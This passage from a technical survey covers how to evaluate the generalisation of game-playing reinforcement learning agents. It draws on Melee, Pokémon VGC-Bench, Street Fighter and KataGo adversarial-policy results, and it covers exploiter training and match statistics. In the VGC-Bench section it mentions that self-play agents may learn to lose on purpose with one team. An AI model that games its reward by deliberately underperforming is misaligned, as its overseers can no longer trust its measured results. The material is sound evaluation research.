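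Janati and colleagues ran a separate test against seven older specialists with no added delay, from the project that preceded Slippi-AI. These specialists play Fox, Falco, Marth, Peach, Sheik and Captain Falcon, and all the games were mirror matches. The 10M model won all 238 games and the 75M won 234. This shows that Faynt can win with several characters without a delay advantage, but the opponents were too weak to show how much the delay matters against stronger ones. Against a newer Slippi-AI model without a delay, the 10M won all 68 games but the 75M won only 58. They don't break these results down by character.

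The researchers also used some of the 14 opponents to choose between training runs and saved versions of the 10M, so those opponents are not fully held out. The resulting bias favours versions that happen to do well against them, but its size is unknown.

Faynt played only two extended-roster games with each character against each opponent. Winning both is compatible with a true win rate as low as 16%, so a single result, such as the 75M's two wins as Roy against one of the Fox specialists, means very little. Fourteen characters are on none of the opponents' rosters, and Faynt played 28 games with each of them across all 14 opponents. At a win rate of 80%, the margin of error is still about 15 percentage points, which is small enough to identify a character that Faynt plays very badly but too large to rank the rest.

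## Changing both sides at once: VGC-Bench and Pokémon teams

Honor of Kings and Melee have few enough characters to list, so testers can choose which side of a matchup to change. In Pokémon, each side brings a team, and there are far too many possible teams to list. VGC-Bench tests whether training with more teams helps agents play better with teams that none of them trained with, and it changes the teams on both sides together. Its results changed noticeably between the 2025 preprint and the version published in May 2026.

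### A grid too large to fill

VGC is Pokémon's official tournament format. Each player brings six Pokémon, sees the opponent's six, picks four to use, and has two on the field at a time. Both players choose their moves at the same time, and a player loses when all four of their Pokémon have fainted. Much of the variety comes from decisions made before the match. A Pokémon has a species, four moves, an ability, usually a held item, and points to divide among six statistics such as speed.

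Angliss and colleagues estimate that there are about 5 × 10^20 ways to configure one Pokémon. Picking six of roughly 750 species and configuring each gives about 10^139 possible teams, and so about 10^278 possible matchups between two teams.

Most of these teams differ only trivially. The division of points among statistics alone accounts for a factor of about 10^50, and moving a few points often makes little difference to how a team should be played. In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) study the singles format, with one Pokémon per side on the field. They estimate that each ruleset has perhaps many thousands of competitive and meaningfully distinct teams. But even 5,000 teams make 25 million matchups, so nobody could play a useful number of games for each one.

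Designers therefore have to sample teams. VGC-Bench's formal objective gives every legal team the same chance, but almost any team drawn that way would be a set of poorly matched Pokémon that no competitor would use. Angliss and colleagues instead run their experiments with successful tournament teams from a public collection. Their results cover teams that people actually play, and the collection determines how much weight each style of team gets.

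### Two rules for choosing test teams

The performance test uses only teams that every compared agent trained with, while the generalisation test uses only teams that none of them trained with. In both tests, each side draws a random team from the test set before every game.

Without these rules, a comparison between an agent trained with one team and an agent trained with 30 would be hard to interpret. If they played with all 30 teams, the first agent would be unfamiliar with 29 of them, and the second might win only because it had practised with those teams.

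Both tests are needed because an agent that divides its practice among 30 teams may play each of them worse than a specialist would, but handle new teams better. The performance test measures the loss, and the generalisation test measures the gain. A specialist could do very well on the performance test and still play very badly with any other team, while an agent that plays every team equally badly would show no drop in performance when the teams are new.

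The performance rule narrows the test when one of the compared agents has trained with a single team. Only that team can be in every agent's training set, so the performance test is a mirror match with that team, which is one cell of the grid.

### The 2025 experiment: 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams

For each number of training teams, Angliss and colleagues trained several kinds of agent and selected the one with the highest rating. Each pair of the four selected agents then played 100 games on each test. The generalisation test used four held-out teams. The table gives the wins of the agent in each pair that trained with more teams.

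| Training teams | Wins on the shared team | Wins on four held-out teams |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 1 | 21 | 45 |
| 10 against 1 | 17 | 66 |
| 30 against 1 | 8 | 67 |
| 10 against 3 | 32 | 70 |
| 30 against 3 | 18 | 67 |
| 30 against 10 | 40 | 45 |

When both agents used the shared team, the agent with fewer training teams won every pairing, and the 1-team agent beat the 30-team agent 92–8. Much of this difference may come from how much each agent had practised that matchup. The preprint lists one training length, about 5 million steps, apparently for every number of teams. If both sides draw from 30 teams independently, the shared team's mirror match comes up once in 900 games, or for about 5,600 steps. The 1-team agent trained on it for all 5 million steps. The difference might be much smaller if each agent had the same amount of practice per matchup, but the 30-team agent would then need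 900 times as much training.

With the held-out teams, the 30-team agent beat the 1-team agent 67–33, and Angliss and colleagues conclude that the win rate "increases moderately" with the number of training teams. The table supports part of this. Over 100 games, the margin of error is about 9 points for a score of 67 and 10 points for a score of 55. The agents trained on 10 and 30 teams clearly beat those trained on 1 and 3, winning 270 of 400 games. But the 3-team agent did no better than the 1-team agent, and the 10-team agent beat the 30-team agent 55–45. Either result could be chance, so the data are as consistent with a single jump between 3 and 10 teams as with a steady rise.

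These margins account only for luck within the games. The four teams form 16 pairings of controlled and opposing team, with about six games each, and the agents might have ranked differently with four other teams. The agents also trained differently. The 30-team agent practised against randomly chosen past versions of itself, while the 10-team agent used double oracle, which weights past versions by solving for the best mixture of them. The 55–45 result may therefore reflect the training method as well as the number of teams.

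### The 2026 experiment: 1, 4, 16 and 64 teams

The published version repeats the test on a much larger scale. Angliss and colleagues trained each kind of agent with five random seeds and gave each seed its own selection of teams. Within each seed, the set of 64 teams includes the set of 16, which includes the set of 4. They used 72 held-out teams and ran 1,000 games per pair, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points.

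| Training teams | Win rate on the shared team | Win rate on 72 held-out teams |
|---|---|---|
| 4 against 1 | 30.1% | 59.5% |
| 16 against 1 | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| 64 against 1 | 30.2% | 66.9% |
| 16 against 4 | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| 64 against 4 | 32.8% | 57.8% |
| 64 against 16 | 35.6% | 56.4% |

On held-out teams, the agent with more training teams now wins every pairing, which is good evidence for the moderate improvement that the preprint claimed too early. But the improvement is slow, as the agent trained on 64 teams wins only 56.4% of its games against the agent trained on 16. The 3-point margin of error is also a little too small, because the 1,000 games come from only five sets of training runs, and an unusually good run affects all of its games.

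In the newer version, the specialist's win rate on the shared team fell from 92% to about 70%, and it no longer rises with the number of teams its rival trained with. The new figure averages over five teams, one per seed, so the earlier result may have been partly due to the particular team or training run. The versions also differ in other ways, including how much human play the agents first learned to imitate.

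As with Faynt's characters, the held-out teams are certain to be new to the reinforcement learning stage, but may not be new to the imitation stage before it. All the selected agents were first trained to imitate human players, and the 2026 version used more than 700,000 recorded battles for this. The paper describes optional filters for the players' ratings and for winners, but none for teams. Since the test teams come from real tournaments, some of them, or close variants, probably appear in the recordings. The comparison is still fair, because all the selected agents started from this imitation training.

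Angliss and colleagues also measured how similar the 72 held-out teams are to the training teams, using a score from 0 to 1 based on how many species the teams share and how similarly those species are configured. The average is between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the seed, and scores range from about 0.2 to about 0.95. They take the average as support for the test. It isn't clear whether the figures cover all pairs of teams or only each held-out team's closest match. The closest match seems more likely, because two tournament teams can easily share no species, which would give a score of zero.

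The maximum is more worrying than the average, since a team with a similarity of 0.95 is hardly new. An agent that trains with 64 teams is also more likely than one that trains with a single team to have practised something close to a given test team, so some of its advantage may come from near-copies. Reporting the win rate separately for the most and least similar test teams would show how much of the advantage comes from them.

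### Scores without a fixed reference

In both experiments, the agents' scores come only from games against each other. A win rate of 66.9% over the 1-team agent means that the 64-team agent is better with unfamiliar teams, but both might still play them poorly. We also can't calculate a generalisation gap for either agent, because teams that are new to one are also new to its rival.

A fixed opponent would help, and VGC-Bench already contains several. One is a scripted bot that scores each available move by simple rules, based on factors such as the move's power and the Pokémon's remaining health. An appendix to the preprint by Angliss and colleagues gives results against this bot when both sides use each agent's own training teams. In order from 1 training team to 30, the four selected agents won 78, 66, 75 and 62 of 100 games. The 1-team and 30-team agents were 16 points apart against the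 bot, but 84 points apart when they played each other. This comparison is rough because the 30-team agent had to use all 30 teams. Repeating the bot matches with the held-out teams would have given a gap for each agent between its results on training teams and on held-out teams.

### Separating the controlled team from the opposing team

The generalisation test also combines the character axis and the opponent axis into one number. Both sides draw from the held-out teams, so an agent always controls an unfamiliar team against another unfamiliar team. If it plays badly, it may not know how to use its own team, or it may not know what the other team can do.

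A modified test could use the same teams to separate the effects of changing each side. Each agent would play a fixed reference policy in four conditions, with either a seen or an unseen team on each side. The reference policy would also play itself in every condition, because the unseen teams may be stronger or weaker than the seen ones. The example below is invented, and the brackets show the reference policy's win rate against itself with the same teams.

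| Team the agent controls | Against seen teams | Against unseen teams |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 70% (50%) | 50% (40%) |
| Unseen | 55% (60%) | 35% (50%) |

The raw scores suggest that new opposing teams hurt the agent more, since it loses 20 points on the opponent axis and 15 on the character axis. But the unseen teams are stronger. The reference policy wins only 40% when it controls a seen team against an unseen one. Write W for the agent's win rate and B for the reference policy's, with the controlled team first and S and U for seen and unseen. Then

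loss on the opponent axis = [W(S,S) − B(S,S)] − [W(S,U) − B(S,U)] = 20 − 10 = 10 points

loss on the character axis = [W(S,S) − B(S,S)] − [W(U,S) − B(U,S)] = 20 − (−5) = 25 points

After the correction, controlling an unfamiliar team is the larger problem. VGC-Bench's two tests correspond to the top-left and bottom-right cells, where the correction is always 50% and the two losses can't be measured separately. With 1,000 games per condition, each corrected loss would have a margin of error of about 5 points.

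The reference policy should be equally good with seen and unseen teams, which makes a scripted bot a better choice than a trained agent. Even then, a team's measured strength depends on the bot playing it. Yu (2026) had *PokaiTrainer*, a newer VGC agent, play 32 teams against each other, and a team that had recently won a major tournament finished last. Yu suggests that the team relies on surprising people, and the agent neither uses that surprise nor is affected by it.

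Researchers who also want specialists for single cells of this test need to be careful with self-play. VGC-Bench has an option that excludes mirror matches, so that an agent can practise one team against a different one. In the preprint, Angliss and colleagues warn that an agent may then learn to lose on purpose with one team and win with the other. When the same policy plays both sides, its rewards cancel out whoever wins, so losing on purpose doesn't lower its total reward. Using separate policies for the two sides would remove this problem.

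### Varied teams in other Pokémon agents

Metamon, the singles project by Grigsby and colleagues, used three sets of teams for evaluation. One approximates strong players' teams, one contains 10 to 20 expert-made sample teams for each ruleset, and the Variety Set contains 1,000 deliberately diverse generated teams per ruleset. For agents trained only on human battles, the Variety Set tests performance with unfamiliar teams. Later agents also trained on games played with these teams, so the set no longer tests this for them.

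The project's most useful result concerns the choice of training teams. Grigsby and colleagues continued training one agent on two different datasets, each expanded from 3 million to 5 million recorded games, counting each game once per player. For the first dataset, the agent played recent versions of itself with realistic teams. It became much better against its earlier self but improved inconsistently against people. The second dataset added games with unrealistic teams and opponents that imitate people. They based their final agent on this second dataset plus new human games, and it reached the top 10% of active players on Pokémon Showdown, the site where most competitive Pokémon takes place. An evaluation like VGC-Bench's, which scores agents only against each other, could easily have favoured the first approach. The final agent still has trouble with variety, and they report that their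 agents sometimes make nonsensical decisions in long battles, especially against rare teams.

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, describe a competition that drew more than 100 teams of researchers. They call the range of viable Pokémon teams a "substantial generalization challenge" and released over 200,000 of these teams for training and testing. Their main rating combines all of an agent's battles, so it rewards agents that cope with whatever they meet but doesn't separately measure how well they play with unfamiliar teams. Entrants who extended the organisers' reinforcement learning agents took 13 of the 16 places in the finals. Foul Play, which won in the newer of the two rulesets, instead searches through possible moves.

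PokaiTrainer also searches before each decision, using a simulator that works out the possible results of a turn. Yu trained it by self-play with 663 teams and compared versions of it on 16 of them. Two versions play one game for each of the 16 × 16 team pairings, which form a complete matchup grid. Each version plays both sides of every matchup, so differences in team strength cancel out exactly, whereas VGC-Bench's random draws cancel them only on average. But all 16 teams were used in training, so the grid measures performance rather than generalisation to new teams.

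The closest thing to a character-axis test was a set of private matches in August and September 2026, in which users could give PokaiTrainer a team to play with. Of the 12 teams they supplied, seven did not match any training team on all six species. The agent won 65% of its 123 games with users' teams and 18 of 31 (58%) with teams that Yu provided. These results show no sign of a lower win rate with users' teams, and a search that simulates unfamiliar moves might well prevent one. The evidence is weak because the opponents' strength is unknown, two people played more than half of the matches, and a team counts as new even if it differs from a training team by only one Pokémon.

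### Matches against people

Angliss and colleagues tested their best 1-team agent against three people, with the team fixed. This changes only the opposing policy. The agent won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced player, who is also one of the paper's authors. It won at least one game against Aaron Traylor, a former regional champion who has played in several World Championships, but neither version of the paper gives that score. (The versions also disagree about the training method of the tested agent, although the reported results are the same.)

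Five games are too few to measure the agent's strength well, since even a perfect 5–0 is compatible with a true win rate just below 50%. The matches, which Angliss and colleagues call "intentionally anecdotal", are mainly useful for what the players noticed. The testers were told to look for a way to exploit the agent over five consecutive games and could think for as long as they liked. They found that it played well at first but became noticeably weaker in certain situations, and that strong players could adapt after enough games and beat it. The agent's policy does not change between games, so a weakness that a player finds in game two is still there in game five.

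An average over a series hides this kind of decline, so testers should report results by game number. Yu did this for PokaiTrainer on Showdown's public ladder, where people bring their own teams and play best-of-three sets. Over three runs, the agent won 53.4% of first games, 50.5% of second games and 61.8% of third games. A third game is played only when each side has won one, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show no decline.

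Three games may be too few for a person to find a weakness. One user played 72 private games against PokaiTrainer, and the agent won 27 of the first 36 and 21 of the last 36. Another user played 34, and the agent won 10 of the first 17 and 12 of the last 17. Yu concludes that these results neither show nor rule out adaptation by a persistent opponent.

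## Opponents trained to beat the agent

An agent's average score against a pool of opponents can hide an opponent that nearly always beats it. In VGC-Bench's 2025 experiments with a single team, the highest-rated agent had first imitated people and then practised against past versions of itself. It lost 83 of 100 games to an agent that had skipped the imitation stage. That agent lost 62 of 100 to a third, which lost 83 of 100 to the top-rated one. Angliss and colleagues take this as evidence that the game is cyclic. The top-rated agent's weakness might have gone unnoticed if the pool had not included the one agent that beat it.

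A larger pool of held-out policies makes such an oversight less likely but can't rule it out. The alternative is to train a new opponent to beat the agent being tested.

### Exploitability

An agent's exploitability is how much a best response to it earns beyond what perfect play on both sides would give:

exploitability(π) = max over ν of u(ν, π) − v

Here u(ν, π) is the average reward of opponent ν against the tested policy π, and v is the opponent's average reward when both sides play perfectly, which is zero in a symmetric zero-sum game. The rock-paper-scissors player who chose rock 40% of the time loses 0.1 per round to an opponent who always plays paper, so its exploitability is 0.1. A player who chooses each move equally often has an exploitability of zero.

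The value V(π) defined earlier weights each opponent by how likely the agent is to meet it. Exploitability depends only on the most damaging opponent, however unlikely that opponent is.

If a win earns +1, a loss earns −1 and there are no draws, exploitability in such a game is 2p − 1, where p is the best response's win rate. Li and colleagues report p for their Street Fighter agents, so the value for an unexploitable agent would be 50%.

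### How to run the test

Small games allow an exact calculation. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released exact calculations for five fairly large games and used them to compare training methods over more than 7,000 runs. For Go, Pokémon or a fighting game, testers have to approximate the best response by training:

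1. Freeze the tested agent so that its policy no longer changes.
2. Train a new agent, the exploiter, to beat it. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm will do, since the frozen agent is as fixed as a scripted bot.
3. Measure the exploiter's win rate at intervals during training.
4. Repeat from other random starting points and report the highest win rate.

The exploiter's win rate is a lower bound on how often the agent can be beaten, because the true best response wins at least as often as any exploiter that training finds. If one exploiter wins 70% of its games, another with more training might win all of them.

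Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, compared the exploitability found by a neural-network exploiter with the true value in games where they knew it. In Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards, the exploiter found 86% of the true exploitability of a player that acts at random. In a much larger poker game, it found 69% for a player that always calls.

In chess, their exploiter learned to beat a version of the agent from early in its training but failed against all the later versions they tried. They suspect that the exploiter never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from. The agent was still far from perfect, since without search it couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. A failed exploiter is therefore poor evidence that an agent is robust.

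An exploiter that starts from random play may never win against a strong agent, so Angliss and colleagues start theirs from the agent that imitates people. An exploiter's success also depends on luck, so Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, train three from different random starts, give each twice the usual number of episodes, and keep the best.

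Keeping the best result can also cause the opposite error, overstating the exploiter's win rate. Suppose an exploiter wins half its games on average throughout training, and the tester plays 100 games with each of 20 saved versions. The best of the 20 will typically show a win rate of about 59%. To get a valid lower bound, the tester has to choose a version and then measure its win rate in new games.

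### Results in Pokémon and Street Fighter

Angliss and colleagues ran this test on the highest-rated agent trained with each number of teams (1, 3, 10 and 30). After 3 million training steps, the exploiter won about 100% of its games against all four agents. Training with more teams improved the agents' results with unfamiliar teams but did not remove this weakness.

Training on more teams may still have made the agent less exploitable. Four results near 100% can't show whether one agent was harder to exploit than another, but the number of steps each exploiter needed to reach, say, a 90% win rate might have. The definition of exploitability also puts agents with more teams at a disadvantage. It requires a separate exploiter for each team and takes the highest win rate over all team pairings, so the 30-team agent is judged on its worst result in 900 pairings and the 1-team agent on its result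 in only one.

In Street Fighter, Li and colleagues tested agents from six training methods in Ryu mirror matches, with three seeds each. They trained every exploiter with the same algorithm and settings, because differences between agents could otherwise come from a better exploiter. The exploiter won 99% of games against an agent trained only against the built-in player, and between 88% and 100% against agents from the five methods that train agents against each other.

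The agents' results against each other varied far more. On the left side of the screen, the best agent's rating was 603 points above the worst agent's, a gap that normally corresponds to winning about 97% of games. Their exploiters won 94% and 100% of games against them. The top-rated agent was vulnerable to a new exploiter even though it came from league training, which keeps a population of agents and trains some of them specifically to exploit the others.

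Both sides played Ryu throughout, so these failures occurred with the characters the agents had trained on. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

### Superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether strong agents are also this exploitable, using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

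Wang and colleagues call their exploiters adversaries. An adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's weights. Because an untrained adversary would almost never beat KataGo, training started against an early version of it and moved on to stronger versions and more search as the adversary improved.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar exploit in their own Go agent, and they point out that human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for the agent. An exploit like this may reveal more about the scoring rules than about how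 well the agent plays. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped KataGo from passing too soon. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, and they trained a second adversary against the patched version.

The second adversary needed about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary beat the patched version in 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, and it worked just as well without the patch:

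| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helps, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. (With only 50 games, the true figure in the last row could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.)

The adversary was a weak player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it. The adversary then played more than 2,300 games on a public server and was ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level. It predicted people's moves as if it were playing KataGo. This put it at some disadvantage, but the researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

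Beginners beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Wang and colleagues require a cycle like this before they call something an exploit. Without it, an exploiter that wins might simply be a better player. Matches between the VGC-Bench exploiters and the benchmark's other agents would show whether those exploiters have found an exploit or are better players overall.

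### Defences that worked only against old attacks

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings, and the original adversary's win rate fell close to zero. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the defended program, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type was the cause. They trained new adversaries against each:

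| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries in the table used a variant of the ring. A fifth used a different strategy and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. Training this adversary took 6% of the computation used to train its victim.

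The nine-round defence made the program harder to beat when it searched more. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But another adversary, from the last round, still won 42% at 65,536 visits, using about a quarter as much computing as the defended program.

This experiment also shows why a benchmark can't replace new exploiters with a collection of old ones. The final program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the earlier adversaries from the nine rounds, so it would have looked almost perfectly robust against a fixed pool of known attacks. Yet the adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% as much computing as the program.

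Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a population of agents might produce more robust programs than self-play. The Street Fighter results are discouraging, although those agents were much weaker. The later *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which an agent does badly. It uses less compute because it doesn't need to train a new opponent.

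### The strictest test, or an unlikely opponent?

In principle, exploitability is the strictest test of generalisation to new opponents. If the best response wins at most 55% of games against an agent, no opponent wins more than that. A held-out pool of opponents can't establish this limit, and in practice a trained exploiter can't fully establish it either. Training an exploiter can prove that an agent has a serious weakness, but the exploiter's win rate is only a lower bound on the best response's, so a low win rate doesn't rule out a weakness that the exploiter failed to find.

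Even an exact result would provide little evidence of how well the agent generalises across the characters it controls. An agent that is unexploitable as Ryu may be unable to play Ken, and the test would detect this only if the tester also trained exploiters against the agent while it plays Ken.

The objection to relying on exploitability is that it ignores how likely the worst case is. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess agent that loses to one particularly clever line of play with an agent that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but the first is obviously the better player.

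*Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* (Davis, Burch and Bowling, 2014) collects evidence from poker that ranking agents by exploitability can give different results from ranking them by winnings. In a pool of Leduc strategies, exploitability had a correlation of only 0.15 with the ranking by average winnings, and 0.30 with a ranking that repeatedly removed the worst performer. The winner of a 2010 Texas Hold'em competition was more exploitable than three of the agents it beat. Low exploitability can also reduce winnings, since a cautious policy may not take advantage of a weak opponent's mistakes. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random is unexploitable but only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

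Unlike ordinary opponents, an exploiter can also play a frozen copy of the agent, which never adapts, as often as its budget allows. Davis and colleagues argue that if a strategy is private, its owner may not need to worry about opponents learning to exploit it fully.

KataGo fits both views. People had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before, so for those users it generalised extremely well. But after the attack was discovered, one of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. Others then used it against several other Go programs. KataGo was unlikely to face its worst opponent only until someone published a method of attack, so how much exploitability matters depends largely on whether opponents have the access and the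 motive to look for such a method.

### What a benchmark should report

If an agent will face determined opponents, as a bot in a game with prize money would, a benchmark should train a new exploiter against each entry and fail the entry if the exploiter has a high win rate, however good the entry's average is. The benchmark must use the same algorithm, starting point and budget to train every exploiter. If an agent will mostly meet ordinary players, its main score should come from held-out opponents who resemble them, and the benchmark should report exploitability separately as a warning.

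In either case, how hard it is to train an exploiter is more informative than its final win rate, especially when all the win rates end up near 100%. Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the amount of computing an attacker needs to train a successful adversary. This measure separates a chess agent with one obscure weakness from one that always resigns, because an exploiter would beat the second immediately. Davis and colleagues propose a related test, in which each agent plays several exploiters of increasing strength.

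Testers can also report both kinds of result, as *NashPG* (2025) does for games too large for an exact calculation. It trains a new exploiter against each agent and reports the average result of 1,024 games between the finished agents.

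## Turning a grid of matches into a score

Readers of a benchmark mostly see one score calculated from its matchup grid and rarely study every cell. To calculate that score, the researchers decide how many games to play in each cell, what to compare each win rate with, how to combine the cells, and whether to convert the results into ratings. Any of these decisions can change which agent ranks first.

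### How many games a cell needs

The textbook 95% margin of error for a win rate p over n games is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula fails when p is near 0 or 1. For example, an agent that loses all 20 of its games gets a margin of zero, even though it might still win a later game. For their 100-game results, Nguyen and colleagues use the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds about two wins and two losses to the record before applying the same formula.

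The first two result columns below use that interval. The last column gives the true win rate at which an agent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of losing every game.

| Games | Agent wins half | Agent wins 90% | Agent wins none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30–70% | 69–98% | up to 14% |
| 98 | 40–60% | 82–95% | up to 3% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 82–95% | up to 3% |

An agent with a true win rate of q loses 20 games in a row with probability (1 − q)^20. This probability is 36% for an agent that wins 5% of the time and 12% for one that wins 10%. In the Street Fighter tests on new characters, the agent won none of its 20 games in 45 of the 99 cells. Nguyen and colleagues give no intervals for these cells and present them only as an impression of how well the agents generalise.

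Small samples also affect any statistic that depends on whether a result is exactly zero, such as the number of characters an agent beat at least once. With 20 games per cell, an agent that wins 5% of the time against all eleven new characters would beat about seven of them at least once. With 100 games per cell, the same agent would probably beat all eleven.

Comparing two agents takes more games than measuring one. If each plays 100 games in a cell and wins about half, their win rates must differ by about 14 percentage points before luck is an unlikely explanation.

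Wei and colleagues report playing around 600 matches an hour in Honor of Kings Arena on one ten-core machine. At that rate, a full grid of 400 cells with 100 games each, or 40,000 matches, would take about 67 hours, and repeating it for five training seeds would take two weeks. Their setup of 200 machines could play one full grid in about 20 minutes, so time is a serious obstacle mainly for small groups. But the number of matches grows with the square of the number of heroes, and a grid of 100 heroes would take the single machine 69 days.

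Measuring the average over the grid takes far fewer games than measuring each cell. Playing six games per cell takes four hours and gives the average a margin of error of at most 2 points, but six games are far too few to estimate any one cell accurately.

Researchers can also play more games between some pairs than others. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language models play chess, poker and the party game Werewolf against each other, with a fixed number of games for each pair in chess and poker. They note that this wastes games on lopsided pairs, while evenly matched pairs need more, and they plan a scheduler that would allocate games by uncertainty. A scheduler that stops as soon as one side looks ahead would make ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. In poker, they reduce the effect of luck by playing every sequence of 100 hands twice, with the players'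 seats and cards swapped the second time.

These intervals assume that games are independent, but they often aren't. Poker hands within a sequence are related because the models retain information from earlier hands, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling whole sequences. In reinforcement learning, the larger problem is usually variation between training runs. Playing a thousand extra games with one trained network gives a more precise estimate for that network, but doesn't show how well a second run of the same method would do.

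### Correcting for the difficulty of the matchup

A raw generalisation gap attributes every lost percentage point to poor generalisation, even if the held-out matchup is harder. In *Hokoff*, for example, unequal hero strength explained most of the apparent difference between the two axes. A corrected gap compares the agent with a reference in the same cell.

Let W be the agent's win rate in a cell and S the win rate of a specialist trained on exactly that cell. The agent's shortfall is S − W, and

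corrected gap = average shortfall on held-out cells − average shortfall on training cells

The second term is there because an agent may fall short of the specialist even on its training matchup, which is a lack of skill rather than a failure to generalise.

The reference can also be a pair of equally skilled players. The formula then uses B, the win rate of the player controlling the tested agent's character, in place of S. The following example is invented.

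| Matchup | Agent (W) | Specialist (S) | Equally skilled players (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight against Knight (training) | 90% | 95% | 50% |
| Knight against Archer (held out) | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| Knight against Mage (held out) | 60% | 95% | 50% |

The raw gap is 30 points for both new opponents. With the specialist as reference, the corrected gap is (70 − 60) − (95 − 90) = 5 points against the Archer and (95 − 60) − (95 − 90) = 30 points against the Mage. The Archer is hard for any Knight to beat, but the agent loses to the Mage because it fails to adapt.

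With equally skilled players as the reference, the corrected gaps are 10 and 30 points. The two references differ for the Archer because B reflects only the balance between the characters, while S also reflects any weakness in the opponent's script that a specialist can find.

This makes specialists a poor reference when every script has such a weakness. In Street Fighter, one type of agent won all of its games against Ryu and 22% against the other characters, while specialists of that type won all of their games against each of those other characters. The corrected gap is therefore 78 points, the same as the raw gap.

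Training specialists also takes a lot of computing time. Each one needs six hours on 128 processor cores, so training one for every cell of the Honor of Kings grid would take 100 days. Letting the scripted bots play each other takes much less. Mirror matches must come out at 50%, and each remaining pairing fills two cells, so only 190 pairings need to be measured. At 100 games each, they take 32 hours on the ten-core machine. But the bots are a fair reference only if the developers wrote equally good scripts for every hero.

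A corrected gap needs more games than a raw one because it combines four win rates, each with its own error. If each win rate in the invented example came from 100 games, the specialist-based gaps would be 5 ± 15 points for the Archer and 30 ± 13 for the Mage.

### Combining the cells

The simplest summary is the mean. A benchmark can also report the worst cell, or the share of cells in which the agent's win rate is above some threshold. The choice matters for two of the Street Fighter agents, one with a random frame-skip of 4–16 and one that chose its own from the same range:

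| Summary over the eleven new characters | Random frame-skip | Chosen by agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 33% | 25% |
| Worst cell | 5% | 0% |
| Cells with a win rate above 50% | 1 | 3 |
| Cells with a win rate of at least 25% | 7 | 4 |

The agent with the random frame-skip is more consistent, but the other has more matchups that it usually wins. Moving the threshold from 50% to 25% reverses the ranking of the two agents, so researchers should choose the threshold before they see the results.

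The worst cell is useful when a single failure would be serious, since one bad cell may barely change the mean. But it is also the summary most affected by luck. Here the difference between 5% and 0% is one game. In a larger grid of 400 cells with 100 games each, an agent with a true win rate of 50% in every cell would typically have a lowest observed win rate of about 35%. Re-estimating the worst few cells from new games removes this bias.

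A mean can depend heavily on a few very weak opponents. In the *Game Arena* poker tournament, Grok 4 had the third-highest average winnings of ten language models but a winning record against only three of the other nine. Its average came largely from big wins in favourable pairings, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player by far.

Including several opponents that play alike shifts the mean win rate, even if the duplication is unintended. The Street Fighter agent with a fixed frame-skip of 8 won 90% of its games against Zangief but averaged 11% overall. The agent with the random frame-skip won 30% against Zangief and averaged 33% overall. If the test had included four more opponents that played exactly like Zangief, both agents would have averaged 32%.

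Adding copies of an opponent is the same as giving it a larger weight w in the average. The larger weight is correct if a fifth or a third of the opponents the agent will meet play like Zangief, but misleading if the copies were included only because they were easy to make. Held-out pools of trained agents are especially prone to such duplication, since several seeds of one method may produce nearly the same player.

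### Elo ratings and the single scale

When agents play each other, researchers often summarise the results with Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. Each player i gets a rating r_i, and the predicted probability that i beats j is

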